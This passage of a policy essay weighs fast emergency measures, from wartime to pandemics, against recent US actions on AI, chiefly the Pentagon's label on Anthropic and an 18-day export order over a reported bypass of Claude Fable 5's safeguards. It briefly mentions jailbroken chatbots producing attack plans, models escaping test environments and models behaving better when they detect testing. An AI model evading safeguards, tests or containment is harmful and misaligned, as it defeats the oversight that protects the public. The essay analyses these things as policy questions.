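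The federal workplace safety agency issued the vaccine rule, which required firms with at least 100 employees to make staff either get vaccinated or wear masks and take weekly tests. It covered about 84 million people. The agency skipped public comment, arguing that the danger was urgent. An appeals court suspended the rule one day after publication, another revived it in December, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January by a vote of six to three.

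Posner and Vermeule would expect judges to grow bolder as fear subsides, and both pandemic rulings came more than a year into the emergency. But American infections were at a record high in January 2022, so a fading threat can't be the whole explanation. The Court's membership had also changed. In May 2020 it refused, five to four, to lift California's limits on church services. That November, after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it blocked similar limits in New York by the same margin.

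The kind of case probably mattered more. Landlords and business groups had lawyers ready, and they asked whether Congress had authorized the measure, the same question that let judges rule quickly on the steel seizure. The prisoners were held on a naval base in Cuba and at first had no lawyers. The government argued that no American court could hear their cases, and that question wasn't settled until June 2004.

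### What a late ruling can repair

A late ruling is most useful while the measure is still in force, because it can stop further harm. It can also affect later cases. The Supreme Court relied on its eviction ruling when it blocked the vaccine rule less than five months later, although Posner and Vermeule doubt that precedents set in calm times survive a new crisis.

Even money can be hard to recover. Landlords could in theory claim unpaid rent after the eviction ban, but many of their tenants could not pay. Former Guantánamo prisoners have sued for damages in American courts and lost. Ackerman's automatic compensation would help people like them, though it could not restore the years they spent in prison.

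Judges can also be wrong to block a measure. The workplace agency estimated that its rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. If that was even roughly right, people died because the rule was blocked, whether or not the legal argument against it was sound. Early review reduces the harm from unlawful measures but raises the risk of suspending useful ones before anyone knows how well they work.

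### How much time did scrutiny take?

| Measure | Period of scrutiny | Length | Apparent delay to the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second War Powers Act | Pearl Harbor to signature | Nearly 16 weeks | Little, as older powers were in use |
| Force authorization of 2001 | White House draft to final vote | 2 days | None, as bombing began 23 days later |
| PATRIOT Act | Administration's draft to signature | About 5 weeks | Unclear overall, none for Section 215 |
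| Bank rescue law | Treasury's draft to signature | 13 days | None to payments, possibly some to confidence |
| Terrorism Act 2006 | Introduction to final approval | 169 days | Police kept the 14-day limit |
| New Zealand's committee | Ran alongside the lockdown | 0 days | None |
| Pfizer's vaccine | Application to FDA authorization | 21 days | Up to 21 days |

These figures overstate how much time scrutiny adds, because a law takes time to write and check even without debate. The workplace vaccine rule faced no legislative debate or public comment, yet officials took 57 days to publish it after President Biden announced the plan. That is more than four times as long as Congress needed for the bank rescue.

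Scrutiny did the clearest harm in the vaccine case, where Britain finished its review nine days before the United States. The wait probably led to some American deaths, though most of the Americans who died of COVID-19 around then would have died anyway, because early doses were scarce and took a couple of weeks to start working.

In the other cases, legislators took days or weeks, but the executive did not need to act sooner. A government's own preparations often take longer than the debate it wants to skip, so the best way to check a claim of urgency is to ask officials when they will first use the power.

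Time was short when runs threatened Bear Stearns, AIG and Silicon Valley Bank, and when hospitals were running out of masks in March 2020. Bankers had hours or a weekend, and hospital buyers had about two weeks. No legislature can write a good law overnight, so officials depended on existing laws. The Federal Reserve could lend to Bear Stearns with a board member missing only because Congress had allowed it years earlier.

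## How have emergency-style powers been used on AI so far?

The Federal Reserve had a standing power to lend in a crisis, but Congress has passed no similar law for stopping a dangerous AI model. When American officials wanted to act quickly on AI between 2023 and 2026, they used laws on military supplies, government purchasing and exports. In June 2026, one of their orders led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide.

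### Reports under the Defense Production Act

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on military supply. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations had to tell the government, report the results of its safety tests, and describe how it was protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

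This was a mild measure, because companies had to report what they were doing but didn't need permission to do it. Biden acted without new legislation, and critics complained that Congress had written the Act to fill gaps in military supply, not to supervise AI. In September 2024 the Commerce Department began the ordinary rulemaking process by proposing a detailed rule on quarterly reports and inviting public comment. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the rule never took effect. The reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they helped officials spot any danger.

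### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's terms banned the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days, until the 27th, to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court ruling.

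Hegseth threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits or to label the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defense work. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. The first threat was also legally doubtful. The Act lets the government move its orders to the front of the queue, but the regulations allow a firm to turn down an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied an unrestricted Claude. Hegseth chose the label, so nobody tested this argument.

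Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could no longer do any business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

The label was, in the strict sense, a shortcut justified by speed. Hegseth used a 2018 procurement law, which the D.C. Circuit describes in its appeals ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law normally requires a department head to warn a supplier and let it respond before excluding it. The department head may postpone these steps if "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise of the authority", but must then hear the supplier as soon as practicable. Hegseth used this exception when he made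 his formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic learned of it by email the next day.

The department appears to have gained little by skipping the warning. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, so the department was prepared to keep using the product for months. Anthropic had also known since February that the label might come. The department's best answer is that the ban on contractors took effect immediately, during a war. The appeals court gave that argument weight in April, when it refused to suspend the label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

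### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Older procurement law | Procurement law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| First decision | Blocked the label in late March | Left the label in force on 8 April |
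| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as "slim." Lin saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

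The majority in Washington thought the department had good reason to worry. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and more than once these had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motives. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that a definition beginning with "sabotage" is about deceit, whereas Anthropic had enforced its terms openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

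The two rulings are compatible as readings of the law, because the laws define the risk differently. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California judge's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the rulings conflict on the facts. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's opinions, while the majority in Washington found that it was reacting to the rejection of a contract term. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign spies into a way to pressure American suppliers. That worry seems fair. The case resembles the British freeze on Landsbanki, where a law also reached much further than most people had expected when it passed.

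The appeals court mostly avoided the question of urgency. In April it had called this one of the "novel and difficult questions" in the case, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September it said any mistake in skipping the warning was harmless, because the department had sent Anthropic its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and on 3 June Hegseth had refused to change his mind. The court also held that a later hearing was enough under the Constitution because of the need to move quickly.

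This reasoning greatly weakens the duty to hear a supplier before making a decision. An official can skip the hearing, announce the decision publicly, and then listen to the supplier's objections and reject them, after which the missed hearing no longer matters. Few officials will reverse a decision they have already announced.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. As of 20 November, the court had not decided, and the label under the 2018 law still stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings favorable to the executive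 in three major cases since 2018.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such uses and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations to defend computer systems. A week before the release, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models.

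At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

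The department had sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a license for a particular kind of export. The department does not have to publish the letter, invite comments or apply the same rule to the company's competitors. In August 2022, it used such a letter to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a license, and about six weeks later it published a rule for the whole industry. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern dealings with specific companies that may be involved in weapons programs. The June letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

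### Was the order legal?

The press published the letter on 16 June. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license when a product might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

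Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible, even though he, a law professor, had filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case. Export law covers technology as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights fit the category of technology well. Its answers might count too, if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks.

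The difficulty is that ordinary users never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet, and the model stays on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

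Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it would be odd to treat access to a model as an export just because rivals can copy some of its abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The same regulations let a company give foreigners in the United States a finished program without treating this as an export, even though a determined engineer can work backward from the program to its code. The essay also points out that the military intelligence regulation applies to a list of countries, while the letter applied to everybody.

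The legal authority therefore looks reasonable for foreign employees who handle the weights but strained for nearly everyone else. Rozenshtein observes that using it on those employees could have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The case was hard to win because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the general law on court review of agencies. The department withdrew the order a week after the suit, leaving little for a court to block.

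### Two accounts of the bypass

Officials and Anthropic agreed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but not on how serious it was.

Rozenshtein reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, which made it possible to operate "a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused. Anthropic later confirmed that researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors, had found the bypass.

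Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It warned that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one, since nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds the results of two weeks of testing. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

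That is specific evidence, and the government has published nothing comparable. But it comes from a company with a lot of money at stake, and outsiders can't repeat the test without Amazon's report. Mayer Brown, relying on press accounts, describes a more serious worry: that the bypass gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. Officials may also have cared less about these particular flaws than about what else might get through. Anthropic answered that nobody, in thousands of hours of testing, had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of attacks.

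The two sides also differ about the days before the letter. Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions a request to fix the bypass or a refusal to do so. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. If he is wrong, the government skipped the most obvious first step, which was to ask Anthropic for a fix.

### Eighteen days

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter on 26 June. It allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day, while access to Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organizations.

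In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

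That account, if accurate, is awkward for the government because its own testers were praising the safeguards that had supposedly justified the order. In a brief public explanation, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, share what it learns about bypasses, and set aside computing power for government testing. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation and others were new. They have outlasted the order.

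### GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. It did not use a letter to do this. Mayer Brown quotes a 26 June announcement, evidently OpenAI's, in which the developer says it previewed the model's abilities to officials and gave them the partners' names. The developer called the limits a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

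A request involves no statute, license or deadline, and it gives a court nothing to review. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models on a Friday evening. The request may well have been sensible, and vetted partners could start using the model while officials examined it. But a request is the least visible of these measures, and a company that expects to need the government's goodwill is unlikely to complain about it.

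### The four tests

| Measure | Step it skipped | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting order of 2023 | Legislation | Nearly 15 months |
| Supply chain label under the 2018 law | Hearing the supplier first | In force since March 2026 |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Public comment | 18 days |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | All formal procedure | Weeks, by OpenAI's estimate |

The benefit of the June order depends on what attackers could have done without Fable 5. Suppose, hypothetically, that the bypass let them cause $100 million of damage a day, but they could cause $95 million with other public models. Switching off Fable 5 for 18 days would then prevent $90 million of damage, not $1.8 billion. If Anthropic's tests are right, the real share of damage prevented was even lower than the 5% in this example. People who defend computer systems also lost a useful tool for those 18 days.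 The order did lead to a better safeguard against one bypass method, though Anthropic might have built it if officials had asked.

The order was also poorly suited to its apparent purpose. It restricted only foreigners, but an American criminal can use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal can. It protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

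Acting quickly is easier to defend here than in the Pentagon case. The models had been out for three days, and if the bypass was as grave as Sacks said, a month of public comment would have been far too slow, though a weekend of talks with the company's engineers was a realistic alternative. Officials had good reason not to publish a method that attackers could copy, but urgency did not prevent them from explaining in the following days how serious they thought the bypass was and what Anthropic had to do to satisfy them.

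The June order ended far sooner than most of the measures in earlier sections. It had a clear end point, it hurt a great many users, and the government had its own reasons to settle, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI companies. The supply chain label has none of these features. It mainly hurts one firm and has no clear end point. The department also withdrew the June order without conceding that it had lacked the authority, so its claim to that legal power remains.

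The evidence is mixed on whether the government misused its powers. It reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. In August a judge found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic a few months earlier. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, the government lifted the controls once it had a fix, and it sought limits on OpenAI's model two weeks after the letter. The order was probably not purely a vendetta, though hostility could still have made officials quicker to assume the worst.

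This is hard to settle because the government has not fully explained its reasons. The public has the text of the letter but not Amazon's report or the government's assessment of it. Officials have not said which foreign intelligence use they feared, why they included citizens of allied countries, or whether they asked for a fix before acting. It is also unclear what standard Fable 5 failed on 12 June and met on 30 June, so another company cannot know whether its next model would pass.

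## What does the record predict for fast measures on AI?

The June order that took Claude Fable 5 offline lasted 18 days, but several measures that politicians and AI companies have proposed since then would last for years. Past emergencies can help us judge these proposals only to the extent that AI resembles a war, a terrorist threat, a bank run or a pandemic. AI most resembles a terrorist threat, which is discouraging because legislatures have found counter-terrorism powers very hard to end. But switching off a model is easier to undo than almost anything governments did in those emergencies.

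### How AI compares with the four emergencies

| | War | Terrorism | Bank run | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the harm happened? | Yes | Yes, with more feared | Under way | Under way | Small incidents, with catastrophe forecast |
| Is there a clear end? | Victory or armistice | No | Lenders stop fleeing | Gradual | No |
| Who has the expertise? | Armed forces and industry | Secret agencies | Banks and the central bank | Scientists in many places | Mostly AI companies |
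| How soon do mistakes show? | Months | Years | Days | Weeks, with a good trial | Hours for a needless shutdown, perhaps never for a missed danger |
| Can people undo the harm? | Rarely | No | Partly | No | Not once a model's weights have spread |
| Do rivals abroad gain from restraint? | Yes | Hardly | No | No | Disputed |

Roosevelt and Bush asked for new powers after an attack, whereas most of the harm people fear from AI is still a forecast. There have been warnings, however. The California governor's announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Kornbluh cites a government test in which investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the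 power grid. None of this was a catastrophe, and a forecast is weaker grounds for haste than an attack because it may be wrong. The least trustworthy forecasts are those that no evidence could refute, such as General DeWitt's belief that the absence of sabotage showed that sabotage was coming.

Waiting for visible harm can also be a mistake, as many governments learned in early 2020, but a forecast usually leaves time for debate. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees "a meaningful risk" that AI will take over within a year, perhaps within six months. Even on that timetable Congress could spend weeks on a law, since it finished the bank rescue in 13 days and the PATRIOT Act in about five weeks. Amodei is right that Congress can take years to act, but disagreement takes up most of that time, and skipping the debate doesn't create a majority. Democrats will control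 both chambers from January 2027, yet any AI law will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

An AI emergency would also have no recognizable end point. Models keep improving, so officials could claim an emergency in almost any year, much as presidents have done with Iran since 1979. This weakens the case for hurried powers unless the law sets an end date, and even then the powers often outlast that date.

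Most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, notes that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. Kornbluh puts the budget of the federal AI testing center at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the FDA spends on overseeing drugs. Even a small group of officials deciding quickly may know little more than legislators do, and they depend on whichever company talks to them first. The June order, for example, began with a report from Amazon. Until the government has its own experts inside the companies, haste is riskier for AI than it was for radar or vaccines.

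Speed is easiest to defend for a temporary shutdown, because officials can quickly learn if it was a mistake. If they shut down a safe model, its customers complain within hours, much as the Federal Reserve could see an emergency loan's effect on a run within days. If they approve a dangerous model, nothing may happen for months, and tests may miss the danger because some models behave better when they detect testing. A quick approval is therefore more like the authorization of hydroxychloroquine. A mistaken permanent ban is also hard to detect, because nobody can observe the drugs that the blocked model would have helped to discover.

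A company can switch a model off and on again as long as the model runs only on its own servers. Once a thief has copied the weights or the developer has published them, nobody can recall them. The case for acting fast is strongest just before the weights get out, and much weaker afterwards, when an order against the original developer achieves little.

Rivalry with China is the best argument for speeding AI up. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If a rule delayed American companies by 90 days and China did not slow down, they would lose between a quarter and a half of that lead. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing the American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn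 from and worse methods to steal. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but they don't establish its size.

America's enemies also gained from delay in 1942. This was a good reason to buy aircraft without sealed bids, but it did not justify holding Japanese Americans without hearings. Similarly, the race with China may justify building power stations faster without justifying the removal of a safety test that takes a few days.

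### What the current proposals would do

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | End date | Review | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's shutdown order | An "emergency" | The state | None announced | Courts, probably afterwards | The Federal Reserve's 1932 lending power |
| Amodei's blocking power | Dangerous capability without matching safeguards | A federal agency | None, as a standing power | A set administrative process | The FDA's ordinary drug approvals |
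| Sanders–Casar permits | Work on "advanced" AI | A new secretary of AI | None, as a standing power | Courts, unless Congress excludes them | Britain's 1940 Act |
| Antitrust waiver | Not set | The US government | Not set | Not set | Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act |
| Moratorium on state AI rules (2025) | None | Congress | Ten years in the House version | None before expiry | Extra items attached to urgent bills |

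California's Government Operations Agency published its AI safety recommendations on 18 November 2026, with advice from four outside experts. They are not yet a bill. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

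The governor's announcement doesn't define an emergency or name the official who would give the order. A federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would allow similar orders against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, objects that both phrases require judgment and give officials nothing to measure.

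The Federal Reserve's power to lend in "unusual and exigent circumstances" was just as vague. It worked in 2008, partly because Congress had granted it long before and several board members had to agree, but the Fed also stretched it to take over most of AIG. A California shutdown would probably be quick and fairly short, since the model's customers would press for its return. The main danger is that a governor could use the vague trigger to punish a company. The legislature could reduce this risk, while barely slowing a shutdown, by requiring two or three officials to sign the order and making it expire after a couple of weeks unless a judge extends it.

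In June, Amodei proposed that outside testers check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that carried unacceptable risks. According to Parekh, Amodei's November plan would also let the government stop a company from training a model for its own use, and a qualified agency would block models that cross a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train".

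The plan would not require anyone to declare an emergency. If Congress debates it properly, it is not a shortcut justified by speed, and the ordinary record of drug and aircraft regulation is a better guide to it than the history of shortcuts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is still a warning, because an agency that can stop a company from training its next model has even more leverage over that company than Hegseth had. Amodei asks for a defined process and protection against political favoritism, and these parts of the plan matter as much as the threshold.

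The plan also includes a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic has adopted only 14. It also reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei defends the training delay as a sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

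A waiting period has the great advantage of ending automatically for each model, without a repeal vote. Its weak point is the definition of recursive self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a company's training software would count. If the law leaves that open, government lawyers and companies will settle it later, as they did with "relevant" in Section 215.

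**The Sanders–Casar bill.** Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and make companies get permits for work on "advanced" AI. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue the permits. Its secretary would decide what counts as "advanced", could move the threshold as the technology changes, and would have complete access to the companies' computers and buildings. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.

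Letting a secretary move the threshold resembles the British Act of 1940, which left ministers to write the rules later. The power is useful because a number Congress fixed in 2027 would soon be out of date. But a secretary could also raise the threshold until it covered nobody, or lower it to catch a company the president disliked. Requiring public comment before each change would make both harder.

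The bill has been in a Senate committee since September, and Gioino reports that Sanders plans to bring it back in January. His "national emergency" speech of 2 December created no power, so it had no trigger, end date or review. A presidential declaration would be a far bigger step, because it would let the president use emergency powers in other laws and Congress would struggle to end it.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety with each other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies don't need to wait for a waiver to work on safety.

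The Defense Production Act offers a tested way to let competitors coordinate in an emergency. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act's section on voluntary agreements to let competing suppliers of medical equipment work together. The attorney general first had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and the agreement was to expire after five years. Similar terms would suit talks among AI companies about how to report dangerous flaws, but they would suit an agreement to release models more slowly much less well, because companies that jointly hold back products can also keep prices high. An antitrust waiver without an end date would probably last, since the companies would want to keep it and the harm to everyone else would be hard to see.

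**Measures to speed AI up.** In 2025 Republicans added a moratorium on state AI regulation to a large spending bill, as GovTech reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump called for national AI standards and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026).

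Companies reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules, and a federal law could address that. But the moratorium would have stopped the states from deliberating for ten years, a very long time in AI, and would have set no federal rules. Its sponsors also attached it to a bill their party was anxious to pass, like the extra items Sir John Chilcot described. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would preserve debate in the states but give companies less of the uniformity they want.

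The federal government has also used a declared emergency to speed up energy projects. Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, partly because new technology would need so much electricity. The Interior Department then cut some environmental reviews of energy projects from as long as two years to 28 days at most. The declaration's definition of energy left out wind and solar power, which makes the claim of a desperate shortage less convincing. Operation Warp Speed is a better model for moving fast, because the government risked its money early and kept the vaccine trials.

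### A short stop and a standing license

The inequality *D* > *E* + *P* shows why the same fear of AI can justify one fast measure and not another. *D* is the expected loss from delay, *E* is the added loss from hasty errors, and *P* is the loss from misuse or from a power that lasts too long. The numbers below are invented.

In the first case, officials suspect that a model on the market is dangerous. They can immediately suspend it for 30 days, or hold a 30-day hearing first. In the second case, Congress can rush through a five-year licensing law or debate it for six months.

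| | 30-day suspension | Five-year licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster during the normal procedure | 2% | 3% |
| Damage from the disaster | 1,000 units | 1,000 units |
| Share of damage the measure prevents | 60% | 40% |
| *D* | 12 | 12 |
| *E* | 4.5 | 15 |
| *P* | 2 | 20 |
| Is haste worth it? | Yes, 12 > 6.5 | No, 12 < 35 |

For the suspension, *E* is based on an assumed 75 percent chance that the hearing would have shown the suspension to be unnecessary, and an assumed 6 units of harm from losing the model for a month. *P* is based on an assumed 5 percent chance that officials are really punishing the company, which would do 40 units of harm. Each year for five years, the hurried licensing law does 3 more units of harm through errors and 4 more through misuse than a law that Congress had debated.

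Whether the suspension is worthwhile depends on the share of damage it prevents. If attackers can do nearly as much with other models, that share might fall from 60 percent to 5 percent, and *D* would fall from 12 to 1. The suspension stops being worthwhile once the share drops below about a third. Anthropic's argument over Fable 5 was essentially that the share was very low.

Whether haste is worthwhile for the licensing law depends mainly on how long the law is assumed to last. If the hurried version expires after six months, when a better law can replace it, *E* and *P* together come to 3.5 units and haste is worthwhile. But if there is a 70 percent chance that Congress renews the hurried version for the other four and a half years, their expected total rises to about 26 units and haste is a mistake again. On these numbers, a six-month sunset clause makes haste worthwhile only if the chance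 of such a renewal is below about 27 percent.

A supporter of the five-year law could instead argue that disaster is more likely. The chance would have to be nearly 9 percent over the six months, rather than 3 percent, to justify the rush. The example shows only that Congress shouldn't hurry this particular law, and a licensing system might still be a good idea after six months of debate.

### Should governments prepare emergency powers now?

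*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier 2026), a Cato Institute essay, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency exists. The Pentagon's label on Anthropic supports this point, since Hegseth cited urgency to skip a warning while his department gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude. Such powers can also become normal without a declared emergency. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a new federal framework for AI models as de facto licensing, although the administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Kornbluh calls the government's testing regime secret, voluntary and too weak. OpenAI's position in June suggests that a formally voluntary regime can still be hard to refuse.

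Frazier warns against using emergency powers too early, but that warning doesn't apply to granting them early, when legislators can debate what should trigger them while nobody is panicking. The Federal Reserve and the FDA had their emergency powers years before they needed them. Still, officials who have a power are tempted to use it, as Trump's tariffs under the 1977 emergency law show.

Kornbluh wants faster tools, and thinks the usual American practice of letting expert agencies interpret vague laws has broken down. The Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' interpretations and has let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies. Kornbluh proposes statutory deadlines backed by automatic defaults, modeled on a hazardous waste law. In 1984 Congress banned the burial of many wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by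 fixed dates, and the agency mostly met the deadlines. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed something similar for AI, though as Kornbluh describes it, his proposal has no automatic default. It would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires.

This approach saves time after the debate instead of cutting it short, so most objections to shortcuts don't apply. The hard part is choosing the default. If the default bans new frontier models whenever the agency is late, officials who want a ban can get one by doing nothing. Under a lenient default, companies gain from every month of delay and will lobby for more.

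Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding international rules on AI nearly impossible for now, and that only a crisis may change this. They point to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreements on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, give their AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, and agree on the conditions for emergency decisions under democratic control.

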